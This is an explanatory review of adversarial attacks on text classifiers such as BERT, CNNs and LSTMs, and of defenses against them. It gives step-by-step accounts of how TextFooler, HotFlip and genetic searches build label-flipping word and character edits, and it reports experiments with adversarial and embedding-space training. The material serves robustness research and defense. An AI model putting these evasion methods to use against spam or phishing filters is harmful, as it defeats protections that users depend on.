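# Adversarial training and redesigned architectures as complete defenses for text classifiers, and what small-model evidence shows

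## What a complete defense is and how text classifiers are attacked

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text. Mail services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary messages. Researchers commonly test them on film reviews, to be labeled positive or negative, and on news items, to be sorted by topic. A classifier can be accurate on ordinary text and still fail badly on text that someone has altered to fool it. An adversarial example is an altered input that makes the model err although the true label has not changed. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) explains that security researchers call this kind of tampering evasion because the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model, not its training data.

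A complete defense aims to make the classifier give altered text the correct label. Researchers have mostly tried two approaches. Adversarial training adds correctly labeled examples to the training data, altered to raise the model's loss (a measure of how wrong its outputs are). Architectural redesign changes the network so that alterations affect its output less, or provably cannot change the label. Most of this work uses models that are small by current standards, from simple word-averaging networks up to BERT-large, a language model with roughly 340 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

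### From words to a label

A classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of often a few hundred numbers that represents the token inside the network. The network combines the embeddings and computes one score per label. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. For example, scores of 2 for positive and 0 for negative become probabilities of about 88% and 12%. The classifier outputs the most probable label.

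The main model types differ in how they combine the embeddings. A bag-of-words model ignores word order. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues built one that averages the word vectors and feeds the average to a two-layer network. A convolutional neural network (CNN) applies the same small filters to every short run of neighbouring words. The CNN in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), by Jin, Jin and colleagues, used runs of three, four and five words. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the text in order and updates a running summary at each word. In each layer, a transformer recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens, a step called attention. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer. Its base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and developers train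 it on large amounts of unlabelled text before fine-tuning it on labelled examples.

Replacing one word can make even a BERT classifier reverse its label. The paper *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library of attacks, gives the example of the film review "Perfect performance by the actor". A BERT classifier labelled it positive with 99% probability. When an attack program replaced "Perfect" with "Spotless", the classifier labelled it negative with a probability that rounds to 100%.

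### Complete and detection-only defenses

The term "complete defense" comes from computer vision. In *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Akhtar and Mian (2018) sorted defenses into those that modify the training procedure or the input, those that modify the network, and those that add an external model. They divided the last two groups into complete and detection-only defenses. A complete defense tries to let the classifier do its original job on adversarial examples "with acceptable accuracy", while a detection-only defense flags suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them. Akhtar and Mian placed adversarial training in the first group, where they did not apply this distinction.

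Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) later classed adversarial training as a complete defense in *Salient Feature Extractor for Adversarial Defense on Deep Neural Networks*, where they also call this category "re-identification defense". This broader usage makes sense because an adversarially trained classifier still has to label every input. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) draws the same distinction for text, dividing the field into "robust prediction", which includes adversarial training, and "adversarial detection".

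Detection may be enough when a person can review the flagged messages, but not when the system has to act on a label. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *TextShield* that even a successful detector leaves the altered sentence without a correct label. To make the defense complete, they add a corrector, which replaces the most suspicious words with common synonyms and sends the repaired sentence back to the classifier.

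A defense is called "complete" because of its aim, whether or not it achieves it. In their survey, Akhtar and Mian classify defensive distillation, which retrains a network on its own output probabilities, as a complete defense, but they also describe attacks against which it almost completely fails. They cite work that found new adversarial examples for adversarially trained networks, too. They advise anyone proposing a defense to estimate how well it would withstand obvious countermeasures.

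### What the attacker may change

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, meaning the stated assumptions about what the attacker may change, what they know and what resources they may use. The usual distinction is between a white-box attacker, who has the model's parameters, and a black-box attacker, who can only submit texts and read the outputs. Resources are usually measured in queries, the number of texts the attacker submits. The permitted changes define the perturbation set, which is all the altered versions of a text that the attacker may produce.

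For images this set has a simple definition, since each pixel may shift by some tiny amount. Text is harder. No word lies one percent away from "perfect", a reader can see most edits, and some edits change the meaning. For word substitution, researchers therefore fix a synonym set for each word, the list of words that may replace it. Jia and colleagues write a text as a sequence of words *x*₁, …, *x*ₗ and let *S*(*x*, *i*) stand for the words allowed at position *i*, including the original. The perturbation set is then

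*B*(*x*) = { *x̃* : *x̃*ᵢ ∈ *S*(*x*, *i*) for every position *i* }

A model is robust at *x* if it gives the correct label to every member of *B*(*x*). Jia and colleagues filled each word's synonym set with up to eight of its nearest neighbours from a collection of word vectors that keeps antonyms far apart. Ordinary vectors place "good" and "bad" close together because the two words occur in similar sentences. They then used a language model to rule out swaps that made the sentence much less probable.

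These sets grow very quickly. If a text has ten words with eight synonyms each, every position has nine options, the original word plus eight replacements, so the set holds 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions. A machine that classified a thousand versions per second would need about 40 days to check them all. For IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews that average over 200 words, Jia and colleagues put the median at 10³¹ versions per review and the maximum at 10²⁷¹.

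Word substitution is only one kind of attack. *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (2026) divides attacks in the usual way, by the unit the attacker changes (character, word, token or sentence), and *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) adds attacks that mix levels. Besides word substitution, the attacks that matter most for complete defenses are character edits and inserted text.

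Character edits insert, delete or swap letters, add spaces, or replace a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet. A person can still read the word, but a model that matches whole words no longer recognises it. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026) tested these edits on classifiers for phishing text messages, using F1, a score between 0 and 1 that balances missed phishing messages against false alarms. Under the heaviest character edits, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) working from word frequencies fell from 0.94 to 0.04. A multilingual version of BERT, which breaks unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, fell from 0.94 to 0.80.

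Chiuseni and colleagues plausibly attribute the gap to architecture, but the two models faced different attacks. The attack on the random forest could edit any part of a message, while the attack on BERT could edit at most the ten tokens with the highest attention weights. The test set also had only about 71 phishing messages. Their evidence is stronger that a good score on clean text does not guarantee robustness. XLM-RoBERTa, a second multilingual transformer, started with a higher F1 than the multilingual BERT but lost more F1 under the heaviest version of every attack.

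Goyal and colleagues note that a spell-checker can easily detect many character edits. This is one reason so much of the research on complete defenses focuses on word substitution, where every replacement is a correctly spelled word.

An attacker can insert text and leave the original wording intact. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which deals with models that rank or grade texts, distinguishes local edits to existing words from injected content such as an unrelated sentence. Some inserted phrases, called universal triggers, work on many different inputs. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) describes a way to generate natural, grammatical triggers, which are harder to notice.

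Every text in the set *B*(*x*) defined above has the same length as the original, so a proof about synonym swaps gives no guarantee once the attacker adds a single word. *Text-CRS* (2023) reports that two earlier methods with proofs for substitution alone had a certified accuracy of 0% against attacks that reorder or remove words.

### How a substitution attack searches

Nobody can check billions of versions, so attack programs search selectively. A typical one is TextFooler, which Jin and colleagues introduced and which produced the "Spotless" review. It is a black-box attack, meaning it needs only the model's predicted label and that label's probability.

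The program first ranks the words by importance. It deletes one word at a time, submits the shortened text, and records how far the probability of the correct label falls. For example, if "positive" has a probability of 0.99 with the word "perfect" and 0.60 without it, the word's importance score is 0.39. (The formula adds another term when the deletion alone flips the label.) The program skips function words such as "the" because replacing them tends to make the text ungrammatical.

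Next it takes the most important word and collects up to 50 close synonyms. It keeps those with the same part of speech and tries each one in the sentence. A separate model compares the new sentence with the old and discards the candidate if the meaning has changed too much. If any remaining candidates flip the label, the program picks the one closest in meaning and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that most lowers the probability of the correct label, if any does, and moves on to the next word.

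This procedure needs few queries to the model. For the ten-word sentence with eight synonyms per word, it takes ten deletions and at most 80 trial replacements, while the sentence has 3.5 billion possible versions. On film reviews averaging 20 words, TextFooler submitted 166 texts per review to BERT and cut its accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. A CNN fell from 78.0% to 2.8% and an LSTM from 80.7% to 3.1%. Much of the attack's effect comes from the ranking step. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words at random, BERT kept an accuracy of 68.3%.

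Morris and colleagues break every attack into a goal, a set of constraints, a way of transforming the text and a search method, and many published attacks differ in only one or two of these. Some attacks use a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts, combines the more promising ones and mutates the results. Such searches can succeed where a word-by-word search gets stuck, though they often need more queries. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, argue that almost no model stays accurate against an attacker who can make a huge number of queries. They therefore cap the number of queries, the number of synonyms per word and the share of words changed, and require a minimum similarity in meaning.

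### How researchers measure robustness

Suppose a researcher tests a classifier on 1,000 texts and it labels 900 correctly. An attack then finds an alteration that causes an error for 540 of those 900 and fails on the other 360. Separately, a proof shows that for 250 texts, no alteration in the perturbation set can change the correct label.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
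| Clean accuracy | Share of unaltered texts classified correctly | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| Accuracy under attack | Share of all texts still classified correctly after a particular attack | 360 / 1,000 = 36% |
| Attack success rate | Share of the initially correct texts that the attack turns into errors | 540 / 900 = 60% |
| Certified accuracy | Share of all texts proved to keep the correct label for every allowed alteration | 250 / 1,000 = 25% |

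Li and colleagues also report the average number of queries per text, reasoning that a model is harder to break if the attacker needs more queries.

The goal is to measure robust accuracy, the share of texts for which the classifier is right on every version in the perturbation set. In the example, it lies between 25% and 36%. The 540 texts on which the attack succeeded are not robust, since one error is enough, and neither are the 100 that the classifier got wrong from the start. Some of the remaining 360 may have a misclassified version that the search missed, so 36% is an upper limit.

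The 250 certified texts are certainly robust. Others may be robust too, because a proof usually works with a range of possible outputs that is wider than the true one and so fails in some cases where the model is in fact safe. That makes 25% a lower limit. For the same texts and the same perturbation set, the order is always

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

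The gap between the limits can be wide. Jia and colleagues trained a CNN on IMDB reviews and extra copies of them with random synonym swaps, then tested it with a genetic attack on 1,000 reviews. The model kept an accuracy of 35.2% under attack, but the proof method could certify only 0.3%, so its robust accuracy could be anywhere between the two. For a CNN trained specifically to make the proof succeed, the figures were 75.0% and 74.2%.

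Without a proof, a classifier's measured robustness depends on how good the attack is. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, ran three attacks on the same BERT classifier of film reviews. Its accuracy fell from 84.2% on clean text to 59.8% under A2T, 36.5% under BAE, and 19.5% under their own genetic algorithm, GAversary. Testing with A2T alone would have made the model look much more robust. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because GAversary changed about 21% of the words, against 12% to 14% for the other two, so some of the extra damage comes from looser constraints rather than a better search.

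The upper limit also depends on the assumption that the altered texts keep their true label, which attack programs do not always ensure. In examples from Singh and colleagues, BAE changes a "powerful" piece of filmmaking to a "short" one and, in another review, "tears" to "greed". If a swap changes the sentiment, the classifier may be right to change its answer, but the test still records an error. Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 original film reviews and their TextFooler versions, and the two labels agreed in 92% of cases. Some of the disagreement is probably ordinary inconsistency between readers, but a few of the attacks counted as successful in such experiments likely changed the text's meaning.

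## Experiments that train on rewritten text

The simplest form of adversarial training turns an attack program's output into training data. A researcher trains a classifier, runs the attack program against it on the training texts, gives each altered text the label of the original, and trains a new classifier on both the original and altered texts. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) calls this offline augmentation because all the altered texts come from attacks on one fixed model.

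Offline augmentation sometimes helps very little. In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021), Liu, Lu and colleagues retrained a bidirectional LSTM on SST-2, a collection of short sentences from film reviews, after adding 553 altered sentences, equal to 8% of the training set. The success rates of two attacks, about 94% before retraining, fell by only two to three percentage points. On IMDB reviews, success rates of 83% and 86% fell by five to nine points. The result also depends on the choice of attack. *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages* (2020) describes an IMDB classifier that was retrained on the output of a genetic attack but still could not withstand an attack that writes more fluent text.

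One likely reason is that the retrained classifier is a new model with its own weak points. The added texts were ones that fooled the original model, and an attacker can search for new texts that fool the retrained one.

### Attacking the model while it trains

Online training repeats the attack as the model changes. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, write the goal as finding the parameters *θ* that minimize the average, over all training texts *x* with labels *y*, of

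*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) + *α* · *L*(*θ*, *A*(*θ*, *x*, *y*), *y*)

Here *L* is the loss, *A*(*θ*, *x*, *y*) is the altered text that the attack finds against a model with parameters *θ*, and *α* sets the weight of the altered texts. Because *A* depends on *θ*, the altered texts change whenever the model does. Offline augmentation instead computes *A* once, with the parameters of an earlier, finished model.

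In the version that Ivgi and Berant use, training proceeds like this:

1. The program draws a small batch of training texts.
2. It attacks the model as it currently stands and collects the altered texts.
3. It gives each altered text the label of its original.
4. It computes the loss on a batch that is half original and half altered, and adjusts the parameters to lower it.
5. It draws the next batch and attacks the adjusted model.

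The second step takes the most computation. An attack such as TextFooler may query the model hundreds of times to alter one long text, and online training requires a new attack for every batch.

### Character flips

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2018), in *HotFlip*, made the loop affordable by using the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each number in the input. Their classifier reads text one character at a time. Each character enters as a list of numbers with a 1 in the position for that character and 0 everywhere else. Replacing character *a* with character *b* moves the 1, and the loss changes by approximately

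∂*L*/∂*x*_b − ∂*L*/∂*x*_a

One forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient are enough to score every possible single-character replacement, or flip. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, testing each flip separately would take 13,800 forward passes. A single flip can change the classifier's label. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto switched the label from World, at 57% confidence, to Sci/Tech, at 95%.

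The experiment used AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics, with 120,000 for training and 7,600 for testing. The model was a character-level CNN that fed a two-layer LSTM. During training, the program computed one gradient per text and flipped the 20% of characters with the highest scores all at once. The test used a stronger attack, a beam search. It adds flips one at a time, recomputes the gradient after each, and tracks several promising combinations.

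| Added during training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.73% | 98.16% |
| Random flips, chosen without gradients | 91.40% | 95.63% |
| Noise in the character embeddings | 91.97% | 87.43% |
| Flips chosen by gradient | 92.35% | 69.32% |

Accuracy under attack therefore rose from under 2% to about 28%. Ebrahimi and colleagues consider the remaining error unacceptable and attribute it mainly to the mismatch between the two attacks. The mismatch makes the test more informative, since real attackers can use methods that are too slow for training. However, the test was easy in another respect, because both attacks only flipped characters, while HotFlip can also insert and delete them.

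### Offline against online word substitution

Ivgi and Berant ran the most direct comparison of the two kinds of training. They used BERT-base on SST-2 and IMDB, and RoBERTa-large, a more thoroughly trained model of about BERT-large's size, on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Besides TextFooler, they used their own attack based on best-first search, which keeps a queue of partly altered texts and always continues from the one with the lowest probability for the correct label. Unlike TextFooler, which never reconsiders a swap, this attack can go back when a line of substitutions stalls.

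Their rules were stricter than TextFooler's usual ones. An attack could change at most a tenth of the words, and no swap could make the text much less probable according to the language model GPT-2. These limits seem to have preserved most labels. Graduate students who read IMDB reviews altered by best-first search labeled 96% of them correctly, compared with 98% of the originals. A text counted as correct under attack only if both attacks failed on it. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, in percent.

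| Altered texts in training | SST-2 | IMDB | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 / 80.5 | 93.4 / 41.2 | 84.5 / 50.0 |
| Offline, one random rewrite per text | 91.9 / 83.5 | 93.5 / 50.3 | 85.6 / 52.2 |
| Offline, twelve random rewrites per text | 91.5 / 84.2 | 93.7 / 60.1 | 85.8 / 63.0 |
| Offline, TextFooler | 91.2 / 83.5 | 93.4 / 49.0 | 86.5 / 61.5 |
| Offline, best-first search | 91.8 / 84.6 | 93.7 / 54.3 | 85.8 / 62.3 |
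| Online, worst of 1,000 random rewrites | 91.7 / 84.9 | 94.1 / 68.5 | 85.6 / 66.0 |
| Online, TextFooler | 91.3 / 84.0 | 93.8 / 67.4 | 86.0 / 65.3 |
| Online, best-first search | 91.7 / 85.3 | 94.2 / 78.9 | 86.5 / 68.7 |

Online training with best-first search nearly doubled accuracy under attack on IMDB without reducing clean accuracy, though training took about 270 times as long. More surprisingly, offline augmentation with twelve random rewrites per text protected the model better on IMDB and BoolQ than augmentation with one rewrite from either attack. The random rewrites were made without running the model.

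### Cheaper attacks for the loop

Yoo and Qi built a faster attack, A2T (Attacking to Training), so that they could repeat it. A2T ranks words by the size of the loss gradient at each word's embedding, which takes one backward pass, whereas TextFooler deletes every word in turn. A2T also uses a smaller model to check that the meaning is preserved. It took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

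Yoo and Qi compromised on how often to attack by regenerating the altered texts before each pass through the data, rather than before each batch, and attacking only enough texts to equal 20% of the training set. For BERT on IMDB, clean accuracy rose from 93.97% to 94.49%, and the success rate of their own A2T attack fell from 42.9% to 12.7%, which raised accuracy under attack from about 54% to 82%. TextFooler, which works under looser constraints, still succeeded 66.0% of the time, down from 85.0%. That leaves an accuracy of about 32%, so testing with A2T alone overstates how well the defense works. On Yelp reviews, TextFooler's success rate against BERT rose slightly after the training, from 55.9% to 57.9%.

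Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*, used the gradient to choose the replacement as well as the position. If *w* is a word's embedding and *ŵ* that of a synonym, their attack estimates the effect of the swap as

(*ŵ* − *w*) · ∇*L*

The attack scores each synonym swap by multiplying the distance moved in the direction that raises the loss by how steeply the loss rises. It makes the swap with the highest score, recomputes the gradient and repeats until the label changes. It was about 20 times faster than the next fastest synonym attack tested, which was fast enough to generate new altered texts against the current parameters throughout training. The full method, ATFL, also penalizes differences between the model's scores for a text and its altered version.

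On AG News, ATFL lowered a CNN's clean accuracy from 92.3% to 91.8% but raised its accuracy under the strongest attack in the study, an improved genetic algorithm, from 30.0% to 88.0%. The penalty accounts for part of that gain, since the same training without it reached 75.0%. On Yahoo! Answers, a ten-topic collection, clean accuracy fell from 72.3% to 71.0% and accuracy under the same attack rose from 3.5% to 62.5%.

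These gains are much larger than A2T's, but the two studies used different models, datasets and synonym rules. Wang and colleagues also attacked only 200 texts per dataset, so a figure such as 88% has a sampling error of four or five points either way.

### Successful substitutions tend to be rare

If the altered texts that fool classifiers share a trait, training could target it directly. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) found in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* that attacks tend to replace words with less frequent ones. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended the finding to sequences of words in *Less is More*. For each text, they averaged how often its word sequences occur in the training data, then compared the averages before and after six attacks on a CNN, an LSTM and BERT.

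The average frequency of single words fell in 91% of the successful attacks, and the average frequency of word pairs fell in 94%. Pair frequency can fall even when the attack substitutes a more common word. For example, "stunning" is more common than "impressed", but swapping it into "will be impressed by this tired retread" creates the pairs "be stunning" and "stunning by", which never occur in the training data.

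This does not show that rarity causes the errors, because common words often have rarer synonyms, so almost any substitution makes a text more unusual. Mozes and colleagues found that random synonym swaps on IMDB lowered word frequency even more than the two search-based attacks did. A second experiment by Lu and colleagues is better evidence. They made random swaps in IMDB reviews and separated those that lowered word frequency from those that raised it. Swaps that lowered frequency reduced the probability a CNN gave the correct label, while swaps that raised it made little difference.

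Lu and colleagues then trained models on rare sequences. They adapted an existing method that trains on weighted mixtures of synonym embeddings and uses the gradient to shift the weights toward whatever raises the loss. Their frequency version instead shifts the weights toward synonyms that form rare word pairs. For BERT on IMDB, clean accuracy was 94.1% with ordinary training, 92.9% with the gradient version and 93.3% with the frequency version. Under the strongest of three attacks, accuracy was 3.5%, 58.5% and 64.4%, respectively. Averaged over all three models and attacks, the frequency version scored 69.3% on IMDB and 85.5% on AG News, compared with 68.2% and 86.1% for the gradient version.

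So a simple count of word pairs did about as well as a search for the model's own weak points. The gradient version also trained on more rare sequences than ordinary training does, so much of its benefit may come from exposure to unusual wording. However, the main comparison has no version with randomly chosen weights, so it is hard to say how much either way of choosing weights contributed.

### How little of the perturbation set training covers

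All these methods train on a tiny fraction of the versions an attacker may write, and that fraction shrinks quickly as texts get longer. Doubling a text's length roughly squares the number of versions. The ten-word example has 3.5 billion versions, so a similar text of twenty words would have about 10¹⁹.

In the experiments by Ivgi and Berant, the average IMDB review had 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, or about 10⁶⁴ combinations. Their limit of one changed word in ten reduces this to roughly 10³⁷, and offline training used at most twelve of them. Jia and colleagues trained a CNN on random swaps, which also covered only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and its accuracy on IMDB was only 35% under a genetic attack.

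Counting versions overstates the difficulty, because a model that has learned to treat "film" like "movie" can apply this in reviews it has never seen. Training on twelve random rewrites per review raised accuracy under attack by 19 points. But this training doesn't guarantee that the model will classify unseen versions correctly, and a search program is designed to find the ones it gets wrong.

Adversarial training does not choose rewrites at random, but searches for the version of a text with the highest loss. If the search finds that version and the model gives it the correct label with more than half the probability, the model also labels every other version correctly, because their losses are no higher. One worst-case example could then stand for the whole set. However, no practical search can guarantee finding the true worst case for a long text. Experiments can test whether training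 on the approximate worst cases that attacks do find helps more than training on random rewrites.

In HotFlip, training on gradient-chosen flips clearly helped more than training on random ones. It cut the attack's success rate to 69%, while random flips left it at 96%. The word-substitution results are more mixed. SST-2 is little help in comparing the methods, because its sentences have only about 28 versions on average and all the methods scored within two points of each other. On BoolQ, training on one rewrite from an attack gave about 62% accuracy under attack, compared with 52.2% for one random rewrite. On IMDB, one rewrite from best-first search beat one random rewrite by four points, but one from TextFooler did slightly worse than the random rewrite. On both BoolQ and IMDB, training on a dozen random rewrites did better than training on one rewrite from an attack.

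Ivgi and Berant also attacked the IMDB models with one method at a time, including a genetic algorithm that none of the models had trained on. This test makes it possible to separate the effect of search quality from the effect of repeating the search.

| Training on IMDB | Accuracy under best-first attack | Accuracy under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, random search | 52.9% | 59.1% |
| Offline, best-first search | 58.6% | 64.1% |
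| Online, random search | 68.5% | 79.6% |
| Online, best-first search | 79.0% | 81.9% |

Moving from offline to online training added 16 to 21 points in every comparison. In online training, the better search added about ten points against its own attack but only two against the genetic attack. Harder examples therefore help, but in these results, continuing to produce new ones helped more. Part of that benefit may come from the number of examples, because online training shows the model a different rewrite of each review on every pass.

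Coverage is even harder when the attacker can rephrase whole sentences, because nobody can list all the paraphrases of a sentence, as a researcher could with a finite set of synonym swaps. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes training a detector on paraphrases written by a large language model.

*Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020) combines attacked texts with mixup, which blends pairs of examples and their labels into intermediate ones. The blended examples are vectors inside the network, and most don't correspond to any possible sentence. In the paper's tests on SST-2 and IMDB, the combination gave higher accuracy under attack than either technique alone. With one RoBERTa model, a synonym attack had to replace about 60% of the words, up from 37%.

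## Experiments that train on shifted word vectors

An attack program that works on text has to replace one word with another, because nothing lies halfway between "film" and "movie". It must either test each replacement or, as HotFlip does, estimate its effect from the gradient. Embeddings are continuous, so a program can add a small amount to any number in a word's vector, and the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Many researchers therefore moved the attack from words to embeddings, shifting the vectors during training and leaving the text unchanged.

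Training on shifted word vectors takes much less time than online training on word substitutions. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT on IMDB reviews for four passes through the data. Ordinary training took 79 minutes, training on shifted vectors took 158, and online training on A2T's word substitutions took about 1,600.

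### The objective and the search

Let *X* be the embeddings of a text, f_θ the rest of the network with parameters *θ*, and *δ* the shift added to the embeddings. Training looks for the parameters that achieve

min_θ E[ max_{‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*} *L*(f_θ(*X* + *δ*), *y*) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the shift that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training, which lowers the average (E) of that worst loss over the training texts. The norm ‖*δ*‖ measures the size of the shift as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and *ε* is the largest size allowed. In the usual version the norm covers the whole text, so *ε* limits the combined shift of all the words.

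Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which here climbs the loss in small steps:

*δ*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *δ*ₜ + *η* · *g* / ‖*g*‖ )

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the shift, and *η* is the step size. Dividing *g* by its norm keeps only its direction. The projection Π leaves the new shift unchanged if its norm is at most *ε*, and otherwise shrinks it until its norm equals *ε*.

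For example, a one-word text might have the vector (0.5, −0.2), with *ε* = 0.15, *η* = 0.1 and an initial shift of zero. If the gradient is (3, 4), its norm is 5 and its direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the first step gives a shift of (0.06, 0.08). The norm of this shift is 0.1, which is within the limit *ε*. If the gradient at the new point is (4, 3), the second step adds (0.08, 0.06) and gives (0.14, 0.14), whose norm of about 0.198 exceeds *ε*. The projection multiplies both numbers by 0.15/0.198, which reduces the shift to (0.106, 0.106). The program then trains the network to give the correct label when the word's vector is (0.606, −0.094).

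### Better accuracy on ordinary text

The first experiments of this kind were meant to reduce classifiers' mistakes on ordinary text, not to defend against attackers. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) trained an LSTM on word vectors shifted by a single gradient step of length *ε*. They rescaled the embeddings to a standard size because the model could otherwise have learned vectors so long that a shift of fixed length would hardly matter.

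Their second method, virtual adversarial training, does not need the correct label. It looks for the shift that most changes the model's own output probabilities, then trains the model to reduce the change. The quantity it lowers is

KL[ *p*(· | *X*) ‖ *p*(· | *X* + *δ*) ]

where *p* stands for the model's output probabilities and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Since no label appears in the formula, the method can also learn from unlabelled texts, of which IMDB supplies 50,000. The table gives error rates on unaltered test texts, in percent.

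| Dataset | Neither method | Adversarial | Virtual adversarial | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, film reviews | 7.39 | 6.21 | 5.91 | 6.09 |
| Elec, electronics reviews | 6.24 | 5.61 | 5.54 | 5.40 |
| RCV1, news topics | 7.40 | 7.12 | 7.05 | 6.97 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, short review snippets | 17.9 | 16.8 | 19.1 | 16.6 |
| DBpedia, encyclopedia topics | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.76 | not tested |

Adversarial training reduced the error rate on all five datasets. Virtual adversarial training did slightly better on four of them but raised the error rate on Rotten Tomatoes, which has few labelled examples. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the unlabelled texts outweighed the labelled ones during training, so the model learned to make consistent predictions at the expense of accuracy.

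Random shifts helped less, lowering the error rate on the labelled IMDB reviews only to 7.20%. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is usually almost at right angles to the gradient, so a random shift barely changes the loss. Adversarial training also changed which word vectors were close together. "Bad" was the third-closest word to "good" after ordinary training, but the nineteenth after adversarial training. Training a model to keep the same label under small shifts favors moving words with opposite meanings apart.

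### Several steps for the price of a few passes

The compute needed for the inner search became a bigger concern with transformers. Each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, but standard PGD training uses only the last shift to update the parameters. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) also uses the intermediate steps. The backward pass that computes the gradient for the shift can also compute the gradient for the parameters with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages these parameter gradients over all *K* steps and then updates the model once. With three steps, the model learns from three shifted versions of each text instead of one.

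An earlier method, FreeAT, updated the parameters after every step. Each shift therefore comes from a gradient computed on slightly older parameters and may no longer be a bad case for the current model. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the parameters fixed until the search is over.

On GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. An ensemble of seven RoBERTa-large models trained with FreeLB reached 88.8, compared with 88.5 for RoBERTa without it. These gains are modest, but adversarial training typically lowers the accuracy of image classifiers. Zhu and colleagues cite drops of as much as 10% and 15% on two standard image collections.

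The FreeLB paper states an interest in generalization rather than security, and it measures robustness only against further shifts of the embeddings. On MRPC, a paraphrase recognition task, the researchers searched for the shift that most increased each example's loss. The median increase was 0.0102 with ordinary training, 0.0057 with standard PGD and 0.0036 with FreeLB. This is good evidence that the model's output became steadier around the training vectors, but the experiment did not test what happens when someone changes a word.

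Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, adapted FreeLB to account for tokens recurring across many texts. Their method, TA-VAT (token-aware virtual adversarial training), stores the latest shift for every token in a table. When the token next appears, the search starts from the stored shift instead of a random one. The method also lets some words move further than others. It calculates the ratio of each token's shift size to the largest in the text, takes the gradient step, and multiplies the token's updated shift by that ratio. If a token's shift was half the size of the largest, the method halves its updated shift. FreeLB's limit on the whole text still applies afterwards. The name can mislead, since "virtual" here refers to vectors that stand for no real text, and the method does use the correct labels.

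BERT-base's clean accuracy on IMDB was 95.0% with ordinary training, 95.4% with FreeLB and 95.7% with TA-VAT. On AG News, the figures were 90.0%, 90.5% and 90.9%. The gains were larger where training data were scarce. On RTE, a GLUE task with a few thousand sentence pairs, accuracy rose from 63.5% to 70.0% with FreeLB and 74.0% with TA-VAT.

### A shifted vector is usually not a word

Miyato and colleagues gave the main reason to doubt that such training protects against altered text. A shifted embedding "does not map to any word", and someone who can only submit text cannot set the embeddings directly. They therefore proposed their method only as regularization, a way to keep a model from overfitting its training data. Goyal and colleagues still list virtual adversarial training among the defenses in their survey.

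A model trained on shifted word vectors may give the right label everywhere within a short distance of "perfect" and still fail on "spotless", because the vector for "spotless" lies outside that region. In that case, the training has made the model robust to inputs that no attacker can produce and hasn't helped against real word substitutions.

Tests with real word substitutions partly support this. When Li and Qiu ran TextFooler on BERT classifiers of IMDB reviews, TA-VAT raised accuracy under attack only from 13.6% to 15.8%. But TextFooler had to change 17.3% of the words instead of 6.1%, and submit an average of 2,093 texts per review instead of 1,134. So TA-VAT would protect better against an attacker with a tight limit on edits or queries than these accuracies suggest.

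Altinisik and colleagues compared training on shifted vectors with training on substituted words. They attacked each BERT classifier with four word-substitution programs. The table shows their results on IMDB. BERT-Attack gets replacement words from a language model.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49% | 63.8% |
| Words substituted by A2T | 92.59% | 59.5% |
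| Words substituted by BERT-Attack | 92.63% | 52.6% |
| Vectors shifted to raise the loss | 93.80% | 66.2% |
| Vectors shifted to change the model's output | 93.24% | 71.4% |

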